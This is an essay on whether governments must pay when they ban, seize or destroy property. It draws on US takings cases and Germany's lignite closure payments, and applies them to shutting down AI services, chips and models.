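Governments can cause equally large financial losses without taking possession of anything, and often without paying compensation. When Kansas banned making alcohol in the 1880s, Peter Mugler's brewery lost most of its value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a state does not take property when it bans a use that lawmakers have validly judged harmful to health, morals or safety. The Court applied similar reasoning to the destruction of property in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards, and it did not have to pay for the value of the trees.

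Gold mining did no comparable harm, so the wartime closure of the gold mines is a harder test. In October 1942 the War Production Board gave nonessential gold mines seven days to stop new development and 60 days to stop almost everything else. The Board wanted to save equipment and, above all, to free skilled miners to work in mines producing copper and other metals the military needed, but disappointingly few gold miners moved to those mines. The order stayed in force until June 1945.

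The owners argued that the government had taken their right to mine gold, and a lower court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). It held that the government had only regulated the mines, because the government had never occupied them or used their equipment, and that the owners' losses were incidental to a lawful wartime measure. The government had estimated that losing the case would cost it between $30 million and $60 million.

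Justice Harlan, dissenting, pointed out that this was the only wartime order that expressly required a lawful, productive industry to shut down at severe cost. The government had obtained everything it wanted from the mines, which was for them to stand idle and release their workers, and Harlan did not think compensation should depend on whether officials had formally seized them. His argument is hard to answer on economic grounds. Pewee's mine kept producing coal and its owner received a little money, while the gold mines stood idle for about two and a half years and their owners received none. But Harlan lost, and of all these cases the gold mine order looks most like an order to shut down an AI service.

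The government may also destroy property without paying for it if the danger is great enough. On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, US Army engineers wrecked the city's oil terminals. The government later paid the oil companies for petroleum and vehicles but refused to pay for the terminals. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952) because the Army had destroyed the terminals to keep them from the enemy and had not taken them for its own later use. Justices Douglas and Black dissented, arguing that the destruction had helped to win the war just as requisitioned food did, so the public should bear the cost.

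In a footnote, the majority repeats a story that during the Great Fire of London in 1666, the Lord Mayor would not let anyone pull down forty wooden houses because he feared being liable for trespass, and half the city burned. The story is a good reason to protect officials from personal liability, but a weaker reason to leave owners uncompensated, since a public fund could have paid them without making the mayor hesitate.

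Later rulings blurred the line between regulation and taking. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have usually weighed how much a restriction costs the owner, whether it upsets reasonable expectations about an investment, and what kind of government action it is. In *Lucas* (1992), the Supreme Court required payment when a new rule wipes out all of a piece of land's economic value, unless existing law already barred the use. It added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make that property worthless. Chips and AI models are among these other kinds, so their owners have less protection than landowners.

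### How the tests apply to AI

The table gives a rough classification. No US court appears to have ruled on any of these measures for frontier AI, so the last column is a judgment about which precedent fits best.

| Government action | Closest precedent | Would the government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban new training runs | *Mugler*, *Central Eureka* | Probably not |
| Order a company to stop serving a model | *Central Eureka* | Probably not, especially if the order is temporary |
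| Order owners to switch off chips they keep | *Central Eureka* | Probably not for a short time, uncertain if permanent |
| Take chips or data centers for government use | *Pewee Coal*, *Kimball Laundry* | Yes |
| Destroy chips or models to remove a danger | *Miller*, *Caltex* | Probably not, if the danger is real |
| Copy a secret model for government use | *Monsanto* (below) | Possibly, depending on what the company had been told |

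A training halt would let companies keep selling existing models and use their chips for other work, so they would struggle to show that the government had taken anything. A service shutdown would cost them current revenue, but the gold mines also lost revenue and their claims still failed in court. An AI company might have a stronger claim if the order was permanent or if officials had urged it to build the data centers they were now idling.

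Whether a government owes compensation for seized chips depends heavily on what it does with them. It would owe compensation if it moved the chips into its own facilities and ran its own programs on them, but it might owe nothing if it destroyed them as a danger to the public, even though the owner's loss would be the same. A government short of money therefore has a reason to prefer destroying chips, even when it could have put them to safe use.

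Officials can copy a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, without taking the original, and this raises a different problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected that the Environmental Protection Agency was using and disclosing pesticide data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the agency could owe compensation for data submitted while the law promised secrecy. It owed none for data submitted when the law made no such promise or had already told companies how the agency would use the data. A government that copied secret weights for its own use might therefore have to pay for them, though it would have a much better defense if it had already made access to the weights a known condition of doing business. Ordering a company to delete its weights is closer to *Caltex*,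 since the government would gain no use of them.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require developers of medium-sized training runs to show inspectors their code and data and to hand over saved copies of the model on request. It forbids inspectors to remove data from the site and requires protection against unauthorized copying. These safeguards would limit claims over trade secrets but not rule them out.

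The draft would also require governments to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. The notes to the draft suggest that the US government could do this through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays. Scher and colleagues explain that this might not always be necessary, because large data centers could stay in place and in private hands while monitors watch how the chips are used. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely.

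Monitoring a data center looks like ordinary regulation, while forcing an owner to move its chips is closer to a taking. Monitoring could still lead to takings claims if the government made owners install permanent devices. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court treated a cable company's box on a New York roof as a taking. But the payment for such a small device might be trivial, and companies would probably care far more about the activities that monitoring prevented.

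### The objection to the Sanders plan

A government could also try to control AI companies by owning part of them. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) describes it as a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. The government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful. In principle, those could include training or releasing a dangerous model.

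Law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the plan would be a taking. Stock is private property, he says, and seizing half a business is still seizing property. He argues that calling the transfer a tax doesn't change this, because by the same reasoning the government could take someone's house and call it a tax paid in land-use rights. He also stresses that control of the companies is one of the plan's main aims.

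Somin concedes that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear. Courts seldom treat taxes as takings, so calling the plan a tax may matter more than he allows. But a tax that companies can pay only by handing over voting stock is unusual enough that his argument seems stronger. If he is right, the government would have to pay for half of each company, which defeats the plan's purpose.

His argument does not cover a shutdown order, because such an order transfers no stock. He even says that the right response to dangerous AI is to restrict dangerous uses. Oddly, the government might then have to pay in full for a half share in a company it lets continue, but might be able to close the company's main business without paying anything.

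Public ownership could also make a shutdown less likely. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that regulators may hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of a company in which the government holds shares. American states acted similarly when 37 attorneys general sided with Philip Morris over its appeal bond. The concern extends beyond the Sanders plan, since the Trump administration has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies and has suggested taking stakes in AI firms.

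### Who may give the order

A president needs legal authority to seize property, even if the government offers to pay for it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized the seizure. The Army's takeover of the Omaha laundry, by contrast, rested on a war powers law that Congress had passed earlier in 1942.

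A footnote in the gold mine ruling cites *Youngstown* to show that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, a court order to stop it. An AI company that doubted that a shutdown was legal would therefore ask a judge to lift it, and might succeed within weeks. A government needs a law in place before the emergency if it is to act first and pay later.

The United States had no such law for AI when it restricted two of the most capable models in June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) opens with this episode. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national, including those employed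 by Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government pointed to a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block the method. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It did so under voluntary agreements, though it protested.

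It is not clear whether Anthropic or any of its customers sought compensation. The objections Perez reports were about evidence and procedure. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A claim for compensation would probably have failed, because the government took possession of nothing and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The directive also formally applied only to foreigners, so a court might have regarded the withdrawal from American users as the company's own decision. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

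Another dispute between Anthropic and the government did go to court. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to change its product as the Pentagon demanded. Huddleston and DeHaven describe this as a fight over product design, market access and constitutional rights. In both disputes, Anthropic seems to have cared more about freedom to operate than recovering money.

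### Burmah Oil and the right that Parliament abolished

A right to compensation is also worth less if lawmakers can take it away before anyone has been paid. British commanders destroyed Burmah Oil's installations near Rangoon the day before the Japanese occupied the city. The facts closely resembled those in Manila, but the British judges reached the opposite result. In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government had to pay for this kind of deliberate destruction, though not for damage done in battle.

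It had taken 22 years to get that far, including 15 years of litigation in Burma, according to a speaker in Hansard's *War Damage Bill* debates. The delay had made the claims much larger. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Commons that the Burmah group was asking for more than £31 million plus £36 million in simple interest. With the other claimants, the total came to about £84 million.

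The UK Parliament then passed the *War Damage Act 1965*, which abolished any common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys in war, whether the damage occurred before or after the Act. No court had yet awarded Burmah Oil a sum, though people sometimes say that the Act canceled its award. Viscount Dilhorne, a former Lord Chancellor, told the Lords that the company had established only a principle of Scottish law and that the courts had yet to consider several of the government's defenses (Hansard). The government had warned the claimants in June 1962 that it would not accept liability for compensation. Burmah Oil had received about £4¾ million from a £10 million fund for European businesses in Burma.

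Dilhorne defended the Act mainly on grounds of fairness. He argued that Britain could not afford to compensate everyone in full for war damage. If the enemy had bombed the same installations a few minutes later, their owners would have had no legal right to compensation, so he saw no reason to pay in full those whose own side had done the damage. This is a reasonable way to divide a limited sum among victims, but it would not reassure an owner deciding whether to cooperate with the next emergency order.

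American owners have stronger protection, because Congress cannot abolish a constitutional right by passing an ordinary law. But the courts may still read the right narrowly, as they did in the case of the gold mines. Foreign owners may have a separate claim under an investment treaty, as Vattenfall did.

### Whether a right to sue softens opposition

The best hint that the prospect of later payment can reduce resistance comes from Manila. On 27 December 1941, while Japanese planes were bombing the area, oil company representatives met the Army's engineer to discuss demolishing their terminals. Caltex's representatives insisted on a receipt for the terminals and fuel, and got one written in pencil. The companies evidently wanted proof for a later claim, and they never disputed the Army's right to destroy the terminals. But they had little to gain by refusing, since the Japanese were days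 from capturing everything. An AI company told to shut down a profitable product would have far more to gain by resisting.

The gold mine owners closed their mines without any promise of payment, then spent years fighting for compensation. Their allies in Congress introduced bills from 1943 onward, at first to undo the order and later to compensate the owners. In 1952 Congress passed a law letting the owners sue after the normal deadline. The owners argued that this law required the courts to compensate them, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it only lifted the deadline. The case ended almost sixteen years after the order, and the owners received nothing. Their lobbying did not reopen the mines during the war, so a government can evidently resist pressure from an uncompensated industry for a few years when the public accepts that there is an emergency.

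Anthropic and OpenAI also complied in June 2026 without any known promise of payment. But both had reason to expect to sell their models again soon, and a few weeks' delay costs much less than losing a product for good.

A company facing a permanent shutdown would compare its loss with what it could expect to recover. Suppose it stands to lose $10 billion, gives itself a 30% chance of winning in court and expects an award to cover half the loss. Its right to sue is then worth $1.5 billion, even if interest fully makes up for the wait. That leaves an expected loss of $8.5 billion, which is reason to fight the order, and the company has to do so early, while it can still persuade a judge to block it or a president to withdraw it.

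The legal method that costs taxpayers least is likely to meet the most opposition at the start of a shutdown, when speed matters most. A government that takes possession of data centers gives their owners a strong claim to compensation, so the owners have some reason to hand over the facilities and keep good records. If it only bans the use of the data centers, it will probably owe the owners nothing, and they have every reason to resist.

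Congress could avoid this by writing a right to payment into the law that authorizes a shutdown, so that compensation would not depend on whether a judge called the order a taking. After the First World War, Britain's Act of Indemnity of 1920 similarly gave owners a claim under a statutory compensation scheme, while barring lawsuits over the government's wartime acts. A US version would have to state plainly that the government will pay, since the gold mine owners lost partly because the 1952 law did not say so. It would also need a rule for calculating the amount. Otherwise, AI companies could spend as long arguing over their losses as the owners of the Omaha laundry did, with far more money at stake.

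## Setting the price: Germany's lignite closures

To pay owners in full, a government must estimate their forgone profits, meaning what they would have earned without the withdrawal. Nobody can observe those profits. Owners usually know more than the government about their costs and how long they meant to keep a plant open, and they gain by making the loss look large. Germany faced this problem in 2020, when it promised two companies €4.35 billion to stop burning lignite, a soft brown coal. It then spent years trying to convince the European Commission that the sum was fair.

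### The deal of 2020

A law of August 2020 set 2038 as the latest date for ending coal power in Germany. Owners of hard-coal plants could bid in auctions for payments to close early. For lignite, the government negotiated with RWE, which operates in the Rhineland, and LEAG, which operates mainly in Lusatia. Together they controlled 90% of the country's lignite capacity. The government promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, each in 15 annual installments.

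The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which approved RWE's share, gives Germany's reasons for negotiating. Lignite contains too little energy to be worth transporting far, so plants burn coal from nearby mines, and closing a plant disrupts mining plans made decades ahead. The government therefore wanted one schedule for the whole system. It also wanted to avoid lawsuits, and both companies gave up the right to challenge the closures in German courts or in arbitration. They also agreed to let the government bring closures in the 2030s forward by three years without paying more.

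The law stated the two amounts but did not explain how the government had arrived at them. Neither company could collect anything until the European Commission approved the payments under EU rules on state aid.

### Whether Germany owed RWE anything

State aid is public money that gives some companies an advantage over their competitors. Damages that a court would have awarded do not count as state aid. The Commission therefore had to work out what RWE could have won in court if Germany had simply ordered its plants to close.

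RWE put its total loss at €8.7 billion, with €5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in extra costs. By that estimate, the €2.6 billion in compensation left it far worse off and could not be an advantage. The Commission disagreed because, as in the nuclear case, a closure order would only have restricted how RWE used its property, which German law normally allows without compensation. In 2009 a German court had applied this principle to a poultry farmer facing stricter rules on keeping hens, holding that owners have no right to be shielded from new rules until they have recovered their investment.

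RWE had long ago recovered its investment in most of its plants. Thirteen of its 16 units dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and 14 would have no value left on the company's books when they closed. The other two, opened in 2012, would still have a book value of about €570 million in 2030. The state had also never guaranteed lignite companies a fixed amount of production, though it had done so for nuclear operators. The Commission concluded that Germany owed RWE either nothing or much less than €2.6 billion, so the payment was state aid.

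Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-out Case*, a legal commentary, argues that the Commission gave too little weight to the €2.4 billion nuclear settlement. If a court might have awarded RWE the full €8.7 billion, settling for €2.6 billion was worthwhile as long as RWE had at least a 30% chance of winning. If RWE could have won at most €570 million, losing in court would have cost Germany less than settling. The lower figure seems the better guide, because even the nuclear operators had no general right to compensation for forgone profits. Most of the €2.6 billion therefore paid for benefits other than legal safety, such as a reliable schedule and what Germany called "social pacification".

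### The tests of necessity and proportionality

A government may still pay state aid if it is necessary and proportionate. Aid for closing a coal plant is necessary if the market would not have closed the plant in time, and proportionate if it is no higher than it needs to be. Governments normally show that aid is proportionate by holding an auction. Otherwise they must compare the owner's expected profits with and without the closure.

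Both tests depend on the same estimate of what would have happened without the withdrawal. If a plant would have lost money by staying open, the government did not need to pay for its closure and the owner had no profits to lose.

The Commission found the aid necessary because RWE's plants were profitable. This seems to conflict with its finding that Germany could have closed them without paying. The Commission reasoned that a closure order without compensation would probably have ended the agreement with the companies, including their promise not to sue, and put the climate targets at risk. ClientEarth, an environmental law organization, replied that rising carbon costs would have shut the plants before 2038 and that the deal would only delay the exit.

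By the end of 2022, RWE had closed six units, with about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity, without receiving any of the compensation. Germany told the Commission that RWE had closed them only because it expected to be paid. This suggests that a believable promise of payment can be enough to make an owner close a plant, though the law also required RWE to close these units.

### The first calculation

Germany's first estimate came from a computer model of the European electricity market up to 2040. The model predicted hourly power prices, worked out when each plant would run, and subtracted its costs. Germany discounted future profits by 7.5% a year to get their present value. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), which opened the investigation, reports that on this estimate RWE would lose €1.525 billion in profits and receive payments with a present value of €1.337 billion.

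More than half of the lost profits came from four units due to close after 2030, which in the model would otherwise have run for up to 40 years from 2021. Without those four, the loss was €640 million, less than half the value of the payments. Some of RWE's plants would have been 70 years old when they closed in the model. A separate study for the German government had assumed lifetimes of 40 to 55 years.

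The carbon price was the weakest assumption. Power plants in the EU must buy an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. For the years after 2023, Germany used a 2018 forecast by the International Energy Agency, which put the allowance price at $25 in 2025 and $43 in 2040. The average price had already reached €25 in 2020 and rose to €53 in 2021 and €81 in 2022.

The estimate of LEAG's lost profits depended on the company's plans. It was €1.291 billion, compared with payments worth €565 million, if the model assumed that LEAG would expand into two new mining areas for which it lacked approvals. Under the plans of the previous owner, Vattenfall, the estimate fell to €371 million, less than the payments. Outsiders could not be sure which plan LEAG would have followed.

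The Commission also had trouble checking the calculations. Germany supplied detailed results for only two plants and did not show how the results would change under different assumptions. The consultants who estimated RWE's extra costs for restoring its mines, at €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion, relied on public information and admitted that the companies had better information.

### The revised calculation

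In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. Germany then replaced its estimate with a much simpler one covering nine units that had already closed or would close by March 2025. It valued their output using futures prices, the prices at which traders were buying and selling electricity and carbon allowances for later delivery. It took these prices from the two weeks before closure for units that had already closed, and from late October and early November 2022 for most of the others.

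| | First calculation | Revised calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of profits counted | Up to 2061 | 2026 |
| Power and carbon prices | Futures to 2023, then forecasts and a model | Futures |
| Mining costs | Variable only | Variable and fixed |
| RWE's forgone profits (present value) | €1.525 billion | €2.2 billion |
| Payments to RWE (present value) | €1.337 billion | €1.7 billion |

The European Commission accepted this version in December 2023. It disregarded the profits claimed for 2026, because companies usually sell their electricity no more than three years ahead, but the remaining €2.0 billion still exceeded the payments. The revised estimate was also cautious. It left out income from selling heat and all profits from the seven units closing later, and it took its mining costs from the Öko-Institut, a research institute whose work critics had used against the deal.

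The estimate was higher mainly because electricity had become more expensive. The average German wholesale price rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies. Eight local energy companies complained that Germany was using wartime prices to justify aid it had promised under completely different conditions. Their complaint is fair as a criticism of how Germany set the compensation, because the sum stayed at €2.6 billion even though the first calculation relied on profits from the distant future and the second on profits from the next few years.

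Germany emphasized that RWE would get no extra money for leaving eight years earlier. The total stayed at €2.6 billion, but RWE would now receive it in 10 installments instead of 15. At Germany's own discount rate of 7.5%, the faster schedule makes the compensation worth about 11% more.

### How a higher carbon price can reduce the loss to zero

Niederaußem D, an RWE unit from 1968, closed at the end of 2020. The first calculation counted 14 years of lost profits for the unit, although Germany could not confirm that it met pollution standards due to take effect in August 2021. The revised calculation did not count any lost profits for it.

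To see how this can happen, suppose a 500-megawatt lignite plant runs for 7,000 hours a year and produces 3.5 million megawatt-hours. Based on the efficiency and cost figures in the two Commission decisions, each megawatt-hour emits about one ton of carbon dioxide and costs €15.50 in lignite and €7 in upkeep. The electricity sells for €60 per megawatt-hour.

At a carbon price of €25, the plant's profit is 60 − 25 − 22.50 = €12.50 per megawatt-hour, or about €44 million a year. If the government closes it three years early, fair compensation for lost profits is about €131 million before discounting. At a carbon price of €40, the plant loses €2.50 per megawatt-hour. A sensible owner would close it without being paid, so fair compensation is zero.

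But the electricity price rises above €60 when carbon becomes more expensive, because gas plants must buy allowances too. If each extra euro on the carbon price adds 40 cents to the electricity price, the plant still makes €3.50 per megawatt-hour at a carbon price of €40 and only starts to lose money at about €46. Anyone estimating the loss therefore has to predict both prices and how they affect each other.

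The average prices for 2020 to 2022 give very different results for the same plant:

| Year | Electricity (€ per MWh) | Carbon (€ per ton) | Profit (€ per MWh) | Annual profit (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.50 | 25 | −17.00 | −60 |
| 2021 | 96.80 | 53 | 21.30 | 75 |
| 2022 | 235.40 | 81 | 131.90 | 462 |

This exaggerates the swings, since companies sell much of their electricity in advance and can run their plants less when prices are low. Closing one plant also may not save the mine's fixed costs. But even excluding those costs, the plant would have lost about €5 per megawatt-hour in 2020, the year Germany agreed to the payments.

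### The overpayment dispute

Greenpeace, drawing partly on the Öko-Institut's work, argued that three assumptions had inflated the payments. It called the electricity and carbon prices arbitrary. It said Germany had ignored the savings from closing a plant, which would include almost all the plant's fixed costs and about a fifth of the mine's. Correcting this alone would more than halve the compensation. Germany had also counted four or five years of lost profits per plant, while the Öko-Institut recommended no more than three. After correcting all three assumptions, Greenpeace calculated a maximum of €154 million for RWE and €189 million for LEAG, together about 8% of what the government had promised.

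The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, compared the plants' ages at closure with the worldwide average for coal plants, which is 46 years. By that standard, only three of 15 RWE units and seven of 11 LEAG units would close early.

Germany replied that the 2020 deal, at €483 million per gigawatt, was cheaper than an earlier one. In 2016 it had arranged to pay €1.6 billion, or about €600 million per gigawatt, for eight lignite units to leave the market but stay on standby before closing. This is a weak defense, because the earlier owners also had to keep their plants available, and the earlier price may have been too high. Germany had a better answer to the claim that the payments would keep old plants running. The law set only the latest closing dates, and a company that closed a plant sooner would still receive all its money.

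RWE and LEAG both said they were getting less than they had lost. Besides lost profits, LEAG claimed about €2 billion in damage, including the costs of supporting employees, restoring mines early and giving up coal briquette production. The published decision leaves out the amounts for each item, so outsiders cannot check them.

The estimates for RWE therefore ranged from €154 million to €8.7 billion, a factor of more than 50. RWE's figure includes costs that Greenpeace's does not, but most of it is lost profit. Given what was known in 2020, the critics seem closer to the truth, since Germany's own model justified the payments only if old plants stayed profitable for decades. The energy crisis then made RWE's losses from the closures much larger than Greenpeace had allowed for, so a payment of €154 million in 2020 would have turned out, by luck, to be a bargain for the government.

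### A payment that depends on later prices

LEAG's plants close between 2028 and 2038, too far ahead to calculate compensation from today's futures prices. EU guidelines normally require a government to update the compensation if a plant closes more than three years after the award. LEAG opposed an update, arguing that a contract is meant to settle who bears the risk of changing prices and that reopening the sum would put the whole agreement in doubt.

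The Commission approved a compromise in November 2025. The first part of the payment covers fixed costs caused by the early closure, such as support for employees until they retire or find other work, and extra spending on the mines. The second covers forgone profits, which a formula will determine when each plant actually closes. The total cannot exceed €1.75 billion, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. European Newsroom puts the fixed costs at €1.2 billion, which leaves up to €550 million for lost profits. In simplified form:

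payment = fixed costs + forgone profits at closure, up to €1.75 billion in total

If carbon becomes so expensive that a plant would have lost money, taxpayers should owe little or nothing for lost profits. If electricity prices soar again, LEAG bears any loss above the cap. Neither side has to predict the 2038 market now, and LEAG gains little from an optimistic forecast.

The formula does not solve the problem of the fixed costs, which make up €1.2 billion, more than two-thirds of the maximum, and depend much more on information held by the company. In 2020 the government's consultants estimated LEAG's extra mining and financing costs in Lusatia at only €14 million to €35 million. The €1.2 billion also covers support for employees, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need explaining. LEAG will receive its payments in several installments, according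 to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*.

### Auctions for hard coal

An auction lets a government set a price without estimating anyone's profits. The 2020 law scheduled annual auctions for hard-coal plants from 2020 to 2026, and lignite plants of up to 150 megawatts could also bid. From 2027 the government could order the remaining hard-coal plants to close without compensation.

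Suppose three owners would lose €20 million, €50 million and €90 million by closing, and the government needs to close one of their plants. In separate negotiations, each could claim it would lose €90 million. In an auction, the first owner has to bid below €50 million to be sure of beating the second. The threat of a later closure without payment also pushes bids down, because an owner who bids too high may end up with nothing.

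Auctions work only if owners compete. RWE was the only operator of mines and large plants in the Rhineland, and an auction might have closed plants in an order that did not suit the mines. ClientEarth still thought well-designed auctions would have been better than lump sums. Some of RWE's competitors wanted large and small lignite plants to bid together, but the European Commission thought the two groups could not compete on equal terms. The small plants, about 45 of them, mostly belonged to industrial companies that used the electricity themselves.

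Auctions can also waste money. The lowest bid may come from an owner who was about to close the plant anyway, in which case even a small payment buys very little. And if the government needs every plant to close at once, no owner can lose the auction, so none has a reason to bid low. An emergency shutdown of all frontier AI companies would have this problem.

### How the closing dates have moved

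The energy crisis delayed some closures and brought others forward. Two RWE units, Neurath D and E, were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government let them run until March 2024 to save gas. RWE kept the revenue from those 15 months, which Germany counted as part of the company's reward for giving up operation after 2030. A separate emergency law brought back lignite units that had already left the market.

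The 2022 agreement also let the government keep RWE's three newest units, about three gigawatts in total, in reserve from 2030 until the end of 2033 if it decided to by 15 August 2026. That date passed without a decision. *Braunkohleausstieg 2030* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that the government will not decide until 2027.

RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said in August 2026 that the company still planned to leave coal in 2030 and that the contract was clear. He expected the three units to spend three years in reserve (trend.at, *Deutsche RWE hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 fest*, 2026). The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said in September that the 2030 exit remained in place (*Reiche hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 in NRW fest*, 2026).

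The pressure to delay now comes from people worried about electricity shortages. Germany has been slow to build the gas plants meant to replace lignite (Breitkopf, *Energiewende*, 2026), and some energy experts want politicians to cancel the early exit. In November the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned a new study of how much electricity the state will need (Rundschau Online, *NRW-Landesregierung gibt im Ringen um den Kohleausstieg 2030 neues Gutachten in Auftrag*, 2026).

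RWE's last installment is due in December 2029, three months before its largest units are supposed to close. If the government then decides it still needs them, it will already have paid in full for their closure.

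## How expecting compensation changes investment

The third premise of the argument for a buyout is that expecting payment does not increase what the government must buy. RWE built most of its lignite units in the 1960s and 1970s, so the payments Germany promised in 2020 cannot have influenced the decision to build them. AI companies, however, are still buying chips and building data centers, and a promise of compensation could affect how much they buy.

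### A plant that might have to close

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and earns 130 if the government lets it run. There is a 40% chance that the government will withdraw the technology soon after the plant opens, making the plant worthless. Without compensation, the expected return is 60% of 130, or 78, which is less than the cost, so a sensible investor does not build the plant.

If the government promises to pay an amount C after a withdrawal, the calculation changes:

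expected return = 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × C = 78 + 0.4C

The investor breaks even when C is 55, so any higher payment makes the plant worth building for the investor. If the government promises to repay the full cost, the expected return is 118 and the investor gains 18 on average. The promise moves the risk to taxpayers, who lose 40 on average, without making the plant any more useful. Together, the investor and taxpayers lose 22 on average.

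| Payment after a withdrawal | Expected return at a 40% risk | Highest risk at which building pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 23% |
| 25 | 88 | 29% |
| 55 | 100 | 40% |
| 100 | 118 | Just under 100% |
| 130 | 130 | 100% |

An investor who expects to recover the full cost of a plant can almost ignore the risk of withdrawal. One who also expects to be paid for lost profits would build the plant even if it were certain to close.

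Some American tobacco growers kept planting, and some fishermen have kept old vessels, because they hoped to be bought out.

### The case for paying and the case against

In an influential 1967 argument, the legal scholar Frank Michelman said the government should compensate people who lose from a policy if the demoralization costs of not paying exceed the settlement costs of paying. Settlement costs are the time and effort needed to agree on compensation. Demoralization costs are the distress of uncompensated losers and their sympathizers, plus the production society loses when they, or people who fear similar treatment, work and invest less. If both costs are larger than the policy's net benefit, Michelman argued, the government should drop the policy.

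Suppose a withdrawal brings a net benefit of 70, and leaving the owners unpaid would cause 25 in demoralization. The government should pay if settling the claims costs 10, but not if it costs 40. Michelman saw that nobody could measure demoralization by asking the owners, who might not know the answer and would have reason to exaggerate.

Later writers questioned whether lost investment was always a cost. In *Legal Transitions*, Graetz (1977) examined changes in income tax and made the point that investors bear the risk of new rules even when no rule is formally retroactive. *Transition Policy* illustrates this with an investment that pays off evenly over 30 years. A new tax that takes effect after the first year and applies only from then on still reduces the return in 29 of the 30 years. A ban on future AI services would similarly reduce the value of chips that companies already own.

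In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) analyzed how compensation affects what owners do with land the government may take. If the government's decision does not depend on how owners use their land, paying no compensation is efficient. Full compensation is inefficient because it gives owners no reason to hold back from building on land the government will probably clear.

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) extended this reasoning to changes in government policy generally. He argued that the risk of a new policy is much like any other business risk. Governments do not usually compensate a company when customers stop wanting its product, and the possibility of that loss makes investors careful. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, he used a formal model to show that government relief is inefficient even when private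 insurance also makes people less careful.

Michelman and Kaplow can both be right, because the harm from refusing compensation depends on which investments people abandon. Closing coal plants without compensation works as intended if it discourages people from building more of them, but the country loses useful investment if it also deters them from building wind farms. A government that shut down frontier AI without compensation would want investors to avoid frontier AI in future, but not medical research or factories. It could limit the wider damage by explaining clearly what danger had led to the shutdown.

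In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow complains that readers had often ignored the qualifications in his earlier work, and he declines to recommend one rule for every case. He also stresses that new policies create gains as well as losses. If governments compensate companies for changes that hurt them, consistency suggests that they should also tax the windfalls from changes that help them. AI companies that have benefited from public subsidies might not come out ahead under such a rule.

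Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the result about land. In his model, the compensation rule affects neither how much landowners invest nor how much land they authorize the government to acquire, and both amounts are efficient. The result about land therefore depends on the assumptions. Miceli's assumption that landowners themselves authorize the acquisitions does not fit AI well, since a few companies would receive the money and the general public would pay.

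The law professor Saul Levmore took the case against protecting past decisions further, arguing that occasional, unexpected retroactive taxes could raise money without distorting behavior, because people can't change what they have already done. An unexpected shutdown without compensation would have the same advantage, but it would be hard to repeat because investors would expect the next one.

### Objections to paying nothing

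Kaplow's argument relies on investors being able to protect themselves, but a company can hardly buy insurance against a ban on its product. Masur and Nash treat this as a private market failure and discuss moral hazard as one explanation. Insurers would also be wary because a ban would bring claims from every policyholder at once, whereas a fire usually damages one building. *Uncompensated Takings* describes the opposing view, held by several prominent scholars, that owners should buy private insurance against takings instead of relying on the government.

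Shareholders can still spread the risk by owning many kinds of company. This is enough to protect a pension fund with 2% of its money in AI, but not an employee whose savings are mostly in one company's stock. The lack of insurance is therefore a better argument for helping workers and small owners than for compensating large investors.

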